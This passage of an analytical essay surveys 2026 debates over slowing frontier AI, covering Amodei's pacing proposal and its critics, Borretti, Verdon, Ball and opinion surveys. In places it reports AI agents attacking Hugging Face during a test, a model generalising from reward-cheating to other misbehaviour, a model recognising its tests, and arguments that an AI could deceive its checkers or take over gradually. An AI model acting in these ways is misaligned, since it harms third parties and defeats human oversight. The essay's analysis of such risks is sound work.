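Evaluators inside the buildings could tell the difference, which is a good reason to start with them, but China would have to admit them too. The New Indian Express also cites a model of two rivals in which the laggard keeps racing while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops only when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't make it more afraid. Amodei could answer that fewer chips would still slow the laggard down, giving the leader more time to be careful.

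### Support, refusal and suspicion

Sam Altman replied the same day, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). A day earlier, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had reported that Altman was already discussing with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

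Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect people from customers who misuse a model, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test.

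President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing Stigler, who found that industries often seek regulation because they profit from it. That explains why leaders would seek regulation, but it also gives Trump another reason to refuse. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, also rejected the proposal. The *Global Times* in Beijing described it as a way to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly, so each government feared that a slowdown would help the other side.

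David Sacks, by then out of office, replied that the leading companies could simply stop. This is a fair challenge to people who are still building what they say is dangerous. Anthropic answers that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That is largely right, because competitors are a few months behind. But Amodei also claims that Anthropic's good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. If its example influences other companies as much as he says, stopping alone should have some effect on them too.

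The investor Michael Burry and Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, argued that established companies would gain. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, argued this more fully after Amodei's second essay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone behind them. He also pointed out that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning machines, says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch them off.

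Whether incumbents gain depends on the rule, as with Andreessen's bootleggers. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve hurts the leaders most, because their competitors can keep catching up until they reach the limit. But an agreement among a few companies to slow down together is also the kind of agreement competition law exists to prevent.

Dave Karpf accepted that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while running the company that was winning. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also found a weakness in the comparison with banks. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but METR has no such power over Anthropic, so an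 evaluator who finds something wrong can do little more than report it.

### Borretti on losing power

Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, the programmer and blogger Fernando Borretti explained his own change of mind in *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026). For each subject, he sets out what he used to believe, why he believed it and what changed. He was an optimist by temperament. Born in 1994, he grew up reading about molecular machines and minds uploaded to computers, while the advances he actually saw were thinner screens and cheaper solar panels. AI was the first thing that brought the future he wanted within reach, and he still wonders what anyone would have had to look forward to if the language model GPT-3 had failed.

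He used to expect that he would still have something to do after AGI, because people had automated 99% of the work done in 1790 and become richer, healthier and better educated. He now thinks that a machine that is smarter, faster and cheaper than people at everything might leave them living on payments from the state. He worries about who would keep making those payments, but not about being idle, since he enjoyed being unemployed.

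He argues that people have political power partly because others need their work. Factory workers can sabotage machines and lorry drivers can stop deliveries, so a government has to keep them reasonably content. If machines do all the work, nobody can threaten to withdraw it. If machines also fight the wars, the government doesn't need soldiers who might refuse to shoot. People with nothing to offer and no means of resistance would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

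Borretti offers no data for this, and AGI has no precedent, but oil states provide a partial test. A ruler with enough oil revenue needs taxpayers less. The Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously and give them little say in government, as Borretti would predict. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. These cases suggest that people can keep power they already hold after their labour stops mattering, as long as courts and elections keep working. They don't refute Borretti, because all those states still needed human soldiers, officials and engineers. His argument gives people a reason to settle how they will share the proceeds of AI while they can still go on strike.

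### Borretti on training by reward

Borretti had also expected alignment to be an ordinary engineering problem. Early language models learned by predicting human writing, and they could discuss morality well. Since about 2024, he says, companies have made most of their progress through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task and a program or person scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. He believes reinforcement learning has made models harder to understand and less aligned, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that ranks outcomes.

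The first half has independent support. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and it has no obvious reason to invent such a fault. Borretti's own evidence is only an impression that the models' prose is getting worse, and a model could write badly and still be easy to control.

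The second half is more doubtful. Borretti says that serious incidents are more common and more harmful, and the events of summer 2026 support this. But companies also gave AI far more to do. Suppose models carry out a million tasks in one year and misbehave in one out of 10,000, causing 100 incidents. If two years later they carry out 100 million tasks and misbehave in one out of 50,000, incidents rise to 2,000 even though the models are five times as reliable. A chatbot of 2022 could hardly have attacked anyone, so its clean record is weak evidence that it was aligned.

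To show that reinforcement learning is responsible, someone would have to test the same model on the same tasks before and after it. The closest evidence is the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which a model rewarded for cheating began to misbehave in other ways. That supports Borretti's account of the cause. But the researchers largely fixed the problem by changing what they told the model about cheating, which suggests that alignment may still be an engineering problem, though a harder one than he had hoped.

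### Borretti on giving up control willingly

Borretti's most original argument is about disempowerment. The familiar argument, which Buterin had also made, is that competition will push people into letting machines decide. Borretti finds this easy to believe, but he now goes further and expects people to hand over power gladly, because the machines will seem wiser and more decent than humans. He adds that this impression may even be correct. In that case, successful alignment would not prevent the loss of control and could hasten it.

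He says he came to this through many small observations. He kept finding blog posts, software and newspaper articles that a machine had written. One paper argued against using language models in mathematics, and he thought a language model had written it. A professor defended the practice under their own name. Programmers who used to discuss logic and compilers now discuss prompts. People settle online arguments by posting screenshots of ChatGPT's answers without checking them.

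These are anecdotes, and Borretti collected them because they annoyed him. He judged mostly by eye which texts were machine-made, so he would have missed the convincing ones and may have mistaken some dull human writing for a machine's. He also too readily equates using a machine with obeying it. A driver who follows a satnav can still ignore it, and a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis hasn't given it authority over her treatment.

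His better point is that people's judgement could suffer afterwards. Borretti holds that writing is a large part of thinking, so someone who gives a machine a list of rough points and receives an essay has skipped most of the thinking. The experiment on programmers that Smith cited is some evidence that people learn less this way. If people could no longer tell good advice from bad, they would still have the right to overrule their machines but couldn't use it sensibly. This could happen without anybody deciding to hand over power, so one can worry about it without sharing the cynicism about human nature that Borretti says he has acquired.

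Some of the people building AI share his concern. Altman told the *New York Times* in November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought giving control away would be a "terrible idea". Their customers may still give it away gradually for the sake of convenience.

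Borretti still thinks automation has been good and still dislikes stagnation. He gave up premise 4 because people consult AI about personal decisions, such as whom to marry. No earlier machine was used that way; the loom, for example, replaced only a weaver's manual work.

### Pacing and growth

An accelerationist who doesn't fear extinction might still want AI to slow down. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) puts the idea in a slogan adapted from a military saying about careful movement: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

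One argument of this kind is that going slower can bring more progress if it avoids an accident that would lead governments to impose a ban. Suppose that a year at full speed brings a year's worth of progress, but with a 10% chance of an accident that leads to a ban and five years of lost progress. The expected gain is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. If going at three-quarters of the speed cuts the chance of an accident to 2%, the expected gain rises to 0.75 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.65 years. The argument works only if an accident would lead to a ban and slowing down would prevent most accidents. Trump's response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that a small accident would not lead to a ban.

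The political scientist Francis Fukuyama also reversed his view of the danger from AI. Unlike Borretti, he had never been a technological optimist, and in 2004 he named transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. His reversal is therefore evidence of how an informed outsider received the warnings, but not of why an optimist would abandon a premise.

Fukuyama has also questioned the growth that enthusiasts expect, claiming that an economy growing by 10% a year would need to double its material inputs every seven years. Output would nearly double in that time (1.1<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.95), but material inputs would do so only if each unit of output kept needing the same amount of them. If that amount fell by 3% a year, inputs would double about every eleven years, and if it fell by 9.1% a year, they would not grow at all. LED lamps show that large savings are possible, but such savings are hard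 to repeat indefinitely. Fifty years of 10% growth would multiply output by 117, so materials per unit would have to fall by more than 99% to keep inputs level. Fukuyama is right to doubt that intelligence alone can sustain such growth, but AI could become dangerous long before limits on mining and power generation slowed it.

### Who had slowed down by December

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures limits the speed of AI development, and no court can enforce them.

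In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had halted frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The company still launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Later that month, it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes principles for a federal law. The Straits Times reports that the company put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general release of new frontier models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers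 to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continued.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date. It notes that Anthropic mentioned the delay in its prospectus in October, and released two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The author still believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

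Even a real delay of six weeks is small compared with the speedup from AI. If AI doubles the pace of research, a company that loses 6 weeks out of 26 still does 40 weeks' worth of work at the old pace in the remaining 20. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", which is fair relative to the few months that separate the leading companies.

His proposed speed limit could do more. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. A calculation like the one Yudkowsky did in 1996 shows the effect of a fixed delay. If the first new model takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten models take about two years. A 90-day wait between models would more than double that, while a 14-day wait would add only about four months. However, safety research is exempt, and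 Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

Altman and Brockman followed Amodei a few hours later with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and these limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman admitted this was not a natural position for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote.

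OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limits and still make its agents more capable. Altman and Brockman also did not say who would enforce the limits.

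Google kept up its pace, releasing four models in its new Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The three bills that Zvi says Amodei backed were meant to restrain China, and Amodei was still asking Congress for a law to slow American companies.

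People who fear AI more than Amodei does thought all this was far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require a deal with Beijing. He wants America to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

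## Who held firm, who moved the other way, and how common a change of mind is

Essays by people who changed their minds about AI are a poor guide to how many people did, because people whose views stay the same seldom write about it. The essays can also mislead about the direction of change. Suppose that 40 writers come to fear AI and 40 others stop fearing it, but half of the first group write about the change and only a tenth of the second do. A reader would find 20 essays from the first group and 4 from the second, even though the number of writers who feared AI had not changed.

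### Verdon on fears that come true

Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, still held his position in June 2026. Shortly after the government's order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, he went to a conference in Berkeley that attracts many people who fear AI. There he gave the physicist Steve Hsu a long interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

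His first argument was that fear of AI is a "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for a belief that makes itself come true. He said people steer the world towards what they expect, so those obsessed with an AI catastrophe make one more likely, just as researchers who keep studying deadly viruses may create one and let it escape. He thought Anthropic had caused its own trouble with the government by training a model for hacking instead of aiming for general intelligence.

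History partly supports Verdon. Slow Boring's *It's not "bad marketing" from A.I. companies* notes that OpenAI's founders believed AI might be catastrophic long before they had a product, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took the danger too lightly. Fear therefore helped create two of the leading AI companies. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, adds that warnings about imminent AGI gave these companies free publicity and made governments want their products. Marcus thinks those forecasts were badly wrong, so he has no reason to defend Verdon's optimism.

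But these cases, in which people feared AI and then built or advertised it, don't show that examining a danger brings it about. Noticing a danger can also help people avoid it, and some dangers arise whether or not anyone examines them. A model that writes good software will also be able to find flaws in bad software, even if its makers never think about hackers.

Verdon doesn't follow his own rule either. When Hsu asked him to describe his nightmare, Verdon said he almost didn't want to think about it in case he gave people ideas, but then described a world government that uses a single AI to manipulate everyone. He hopes that describing this future will help prevent it, and people who warn about misaligned AI have the same hope for their warnings.

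He also said that current machines have little interest in their own survival, since they start up, work from a set of notes and shut down. He worried that people who threaten to destroy them could provoke a conflict that would not otherwise happen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later partly support his view. They sacrificed copies of themselves, so they were not trying to preserve their own lives, but they still did harm.

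### Verdon on power and variety

His second argument was that safety rules concentrate power. Hsu suggested that if most countries stopped building advanced AI and Singapore carried on, Singapore would win. A ban would therefore need a world government that could control every large computer. Verdon expected that such a government would attract people who want power, and that whoever corrupted it would control everything. He would rather spread AI widely, through open models and computers that people own themselves. He had already discussed a right to own computing power, as a "Second Amendment for AI", in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

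This is his best argument. Buterin shares the fear of permanent tyranny, and the American government's treatment of Anthropic showed how quickly officials can take control of a model that only one company has. But spreading AI replaces one risk with another. Suppose that a single authority holding the strongest AI has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. If 1,000 groups hold it instead, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

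1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%.

With these invented numbers, the two dangers are almost equal. Verdon answers that people with good AI will defend everyone against people with bad AI. That is plausible for software, which engineers can repair within hours, but vaccines take much longer to make and distribute.

Enforcing a limit on a few large companies would also take much less power than enforcing a worldwide ban. Verdon doubts that any international limit would hold, since he thinks America and China would both cheat on an agreement to pause.

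Verdon also repeated his old argument for variety. He said that people who fear AI want to reduce uncertainty, and that this removes the rare, extreme successes that produce most progress. Hsu replied on their behalf that they would accept plenty of variety as long as somebody reduced the chance of the worst outcomes. Verdon said nobody can make that trade. He compared accelerationists to investors, who take calculated risks and see their wealth compound.

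Investors do make that trade, however, by never staking everything on one bet. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets her whole fortune, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each bet increases the average fortune by 20%, so after ten bets the average is 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about six times the starting amount. But only 0.6<sup>10</sup> of such gamblers, about 0.6%, have any money left, and the average comes entirely from them. Humanity has only one fortune, so a strategy with a high average payoff could still almost certainly ruin it.

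Verdon told Hsu's colleague John Greer that he used to want no central control at all, but now thought some balance was necessary. He could imagine a regulator that sets one broad number, as the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. But he had not seen a proposal of the right scope, and for the time being he still preferred no regulation.

He also said he had sounded so extreme because social media rewards violent agreement and violent disagreement. He deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing one, whatever his private opinion, so his posts are weak evidence of what he believes. The interview took place before the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show whether the attack changed his mind.

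### Andreessen and the fear of stagnation

Marc Andreessen had not changed his view of AI's effect on jobs by about May 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, he called stories of job losses from AI "all fake" and predicted a huge jobs boom. On Joe Rogan's podcast a few weeks later, he described a programmer who manages thousands of bots. He said a bot will redo a design twelve times without objecting, and never gets drunk or complains to HR.

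Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, took this as contempt for workers. It also raises an economic difficulty. Andreessen said that programmers who use AI might be four times as productive, and that nearly all of them were working longer hours. A programmer who is four times as productive and works a quarter longer produces five times as much. Customers would then have to want five times as much software to keep the same number of programmers employed. They might, since people bought far more light when it became cheap. But the long hours show only that programmers who still have jobs are busy, and according to the same report, Meta had just cut 8,000 jobs.

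Andreessen's older worry is stagnation. James Pethokoukis, in *How social media is saving the AI revolution*, recalls Andreessen telling him in 2023 that another 50 years of relative stagnation were likely. Pethokoukis shares this worry. He expects that if America stopped building data centres, it would become a stagnant country in a world dominated by authoritarian China.

Yet Pethokoukis does take superintelligence seriously. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he writes that it could arrive sooner rather than later. He objects to a scenario called AI 2040, in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until that year. In the scenario, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. That growth would make the economy about 48 times as large in six years (1.5 × 2<sup>5</sup>). Pethokoukis suggests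 that one absurd premise may discredit the whole scenario. He has good reason to doubt the figures, but those doubts don't settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous, since a machine could escape control even in an economy growing by 3% a year.

The events of the summer did not persuade other defenders of acceleration. Jensen Huang and David Sacks rejected the call for pacing. In September, the conservative newsletter The Dossier went further and called pacing a plan for a cartel in *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the leading companies might be sincere but noted that a slowdown would also help them strategically. None of these writers had to deny that the attack on Hugging Face happened. Someone who already believes that AI companies exaggerate danger for profit can see a new incident as another chance for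 them to do so.

### Dean Ball on the limits of intelligence

Dean Ball makes a more careful case for premise 4. In March 2026, just after he broke with the Trump administration over Anthropic, he explained in Hyperdimensional the view he had formed in 2023. He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within ten years, but he denies that such a machine could take over the world, even if it had that goal and nobody had built any safeguards.

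Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and argues that it can't replace the data. He imagines Aristotle raising a baby with an IQ of 1,000 in ancient Greece. The child would not grow up to invent all of modern science, because nobody had yet done the experiments.

Ball also relies on what the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls *computational irreducibility*, the idea that some processes produce their results at least as fast as anyone could calculate them. He thinks, for example, that no intelligence could predict exactly where rivers will run in 50 years on a dry planet that is about to get rain. Much useful knowledge is also not written down, and no single employee of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC knows everything its staff know between them.

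A machine that tried to take over would therefore need money, have to deal with unpredictable systems, have to obtain hidden knowledge, and keep running into people whose job is to check things. Ball says that none of these four obstacles would be enough alone, but that together they make a takeover highly unlikely. He says he would change his mind and support a ban on developing AI if he believed that an AI could go overnight from today's knowledge to fully working molecular nanotechnology.

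Two replies appeared soon afterwards. *what if superintelligence is just weak* argues that an AI only has to be better than people at the things that matter, not all-powerful. Humans can't predict where rivers will run either, yet they have driven many species to extinction. *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* answers the obstacles one at a time. Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project without having to deduce them from first principles, and an AI could bribe or deceive people too. It could also deceive those who are supposed to check its work.

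That second reply also gives an example of how fast an AI could think. Ten thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 days of work, or about 274 years' worth, in a day. But this doesn't answer Ball's argument that thinking is often not what holds people up, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Ball's four obstacles are real, but their strength depends on how much control people have handed to AI. Suppose an AI today has a 30% chance of getting past each one. If the chances are independent, its chance of getting past all four is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or less than 1%. If AI systems later run the laboratories, factories and banks, and the chance rises to 80% for each obstacle, the chance of getting past all four rises to 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. The chances are probably not independent, since an AI with enough money can hire people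 who know the secrets.

A reader made much the same point in a comment below Ball's essay. People build the most complicated chip-making machines without impossible foresight, so an AI that could do every human job would not need it to support itself. To answer this, Ball would have to argue that AI will never reach that stage, or that people will keep enough control when it does. His essay gives good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover, but much weaker reasons to doubt a slow one.

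He is more optimistic about alignment than most people who fear extinction. Like Nielsen, he thinks alignment makes AI easier to sell, so he compares it to a car's engine and transmission rather than its airbags. The second reply is that customers reward what they can see. They can check that a model refuses to help with a weapon, but not how it behaves when nobody is watching. Anthropic's finding that a model could recognise some of its tests supports this objection.

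Ball himself doubts that the approach will work indefinitely. He imagines an America that can no longer function without "Claude 10", and asks how hard it would be to align a Claude 11 that learned from its training data how dependent people had become. He also expects some malicious uses of AI to be catastrophic, and he criticises people who dismiss every unfamiliar risk. One commenter on the first reply said that Ball had once ruled out extinction from AI, then called it highly unlikely, and had since written that alignment might become a central issue for him again. If so, his views have shifted somewhat, though he has never published a piece saying he changed his mind.

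### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both camps' views of AI. They call it a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity, which changed almost everything but which people shaped and controlled. Ball thinks they would agree with most of his account.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Methods can improve quickly while the other two stages remain slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

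If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have decades to notice problems and fix them, and premise 2 depends on that. They recommend making society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be ordinary. They don't share the accelerationists' hopes either, since they expect the economic gains to arrive gradually. They also accept that dangerous uses need regulation.

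Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the risks coming mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that, because it happened before any customer had adopted the agents. They could fairly answer that it was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. But slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against a system that does damage while its makers are still testing it.

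The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a related argument in their 2026 paper "AI as Social Technology". In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, his introduction to the paper on Programmable Mutter, Farrell says that writers who celebrate a machine-run state and writers who dread one share the same unrealistic picture. He thinks this picture, including the part that comes from effective accelerationism, helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American government. If officials exist only to carry out a leader's orders, and AI will soon be able to do that, dismissing them seems reasonable. Farrell admits that DOGE had many other causes, but his example still shows that mistaken hopes about AI can do harm even if AGI never arrives.

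### When AI turns out to work

Some people were calm about AI only because they thought it didn't work. After they learned that it did, they drew different conclusions.

Sarah Constantin wrote an essay in April 2023 explaining why she was not worried that AI would kill everyone. Her main reason was that current methods lacked whatever makes human intelligence special. She withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI* and now expects the industry to eventually build machines with minds as complete as ours.

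She had seen so much stagnation that she assumed researchers would avoid unfashionable ideas and investors would not fund them. She concluded that she had underestimated markets after Figure AI, a robot company, raised $675 million; no single technical result persuaded her. When there is enough money to be made, somebody will try the difficult approach. Optimists usually present this as good news, but it also means that someone will probably build a dangerous machine if it is profitable enough.

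Constantin has not come to fear AI. She says she is still not worried emotionally, mostly sympathises with developers, and doesn't know what to expect once AGI exists. Like Ball, she thinks mastering the physical world takes experiments. She revised a belief about what AI will be able to do and left premise 4 undecided.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman had also dismissed AI as hype, but by November 2026 he feared it. A writer for The Dossier went the opposite way. He says in *The Techno-Optimists Are Right* that he used to put AI in the same category as the metaverse, but became a techno-optimist after using it in his business, where research that had taken days took minutes. His experience is good evidence that AI is useful, but little evidence about systems far more capable than the ones he used.

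People who learn that AI is powerful have one less reason to ignore it, but they reach different conclusions depending on whether they expect humans to stay in control of it.

### From studying AI to speeding it up

Some people moved towards acceleration after years of studying AI's dangers. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. In 2025 they founded Mechanize, whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy. According to a notice Hsu published with his interview of Verdon, Mechanize builds environments for training and testing language models, and its customers include the leading AI companies. It was also offering $500,000 a year for an engineer to design tests for misaligned behaviour.

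One of Barnett's reasons concerns alignment. People who feared AI had long argued that nobody could write down human values completely enough for a machine to follow. In 2023 Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations about as sensibly as most people, so developers could use a language model's judgements to tell another system which outcomes were good. His critics answered that they had always doubted whether a clever machine would act on human values, not whether it would understand them.

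Barnett replies that developers can now at least specify a reasonable ranking of outcomes, the *U* in the paperclip machine's formula, which used to look almost impossible. He has a point, and it removes one part of the old argument. But training still has to make the machine pursue that ranking, and the program in the boat-racing game pursued its score in a way nobody wanted.

Barnett also gives great weight to the people who would die during a delay. The three founders argue that full automation will come whatever anyone does, so people can choose only whether to hasten it. Even if that is true, the timing still matters, and so does how much safety research people have done by then. Like Andreessen, the founders have money at stake, since they sell to AI companies.

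Less prominent people have moved the same way. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the blogger says hundreds of people responded when he announced that he was no longer an "AI doomer". The responses changed his mind about one part of his argument and made him more confident of another. Verdon says he often hears from formerly depressed "doomers" who have since started companies. People he failed to persuade have less reason to write to him, so these messages can't show how common such a change is.

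### What happens when the two sides talk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether informed people would change their minds if they argued properly. It brought together 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, a study run jointly by opponents. Half were specialists who worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts.

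Two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical of the danger, estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups expected fairly similar things of the next few years. They disagreed mainly about what would happen later, and about how much evidence is needed for a claim as extraordinary as an existential catastrophe. The sceptics expected slow change and thought humanity would be hard to wipe out, while the worried group thought it plainly dangerous to create something more intelligent than people.

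One of the best tests the participants found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe and lasting harm to humanity at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

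The same evidence may not bring the two groups closer together. Suppose both see an event that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics' estimate of the danger should rise from 0.12% to about 0.6%, and the worried group's from 20% to about 56%. Both groups have given the event the same weight, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 55. An incident such as the Hugging Face attack could therefore alarm people who were already uneasy and barely change the views of confident optimists, without anyone being unreasonable.

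The study was small, and the participants knew the institute was watching for changes of mind. But the study followed the same people throughout, which larger surveys usually don't do.

### What the larger surveys measure

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. As a group, they thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date had been 2060. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparably severe loss of human control was 5% in both surveys. As a group, then, researchers had brought their forecasts forward by 13 years without becoming noticeably more afraid, as Constantin did. But the two surveys reached different sets of people, and only about 15% of those invited to the second one replied, so they can't show how many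 individuals changed their minds.

About 68% of the researchers in the later survey thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of them might count as pessimists by the test that compares having a technology with going without it.

The American public has become more worried about AI, mostly between 2021 and 2023. The Pew Research Center asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. These figures don't measure fear of extinction, since people may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or faked videos.

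Pew's totals also don't show how many people moved in each direction. If the same people had answered in 2021 and 2025, at least 13% of them must have become concerned, but the totals would be the same if 25% had become concerned and 12% had stopped being so. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, whose membership changes, and reports these results only as totals. To count changes of mind, a pollster would have to publish how each person's answer had changed.
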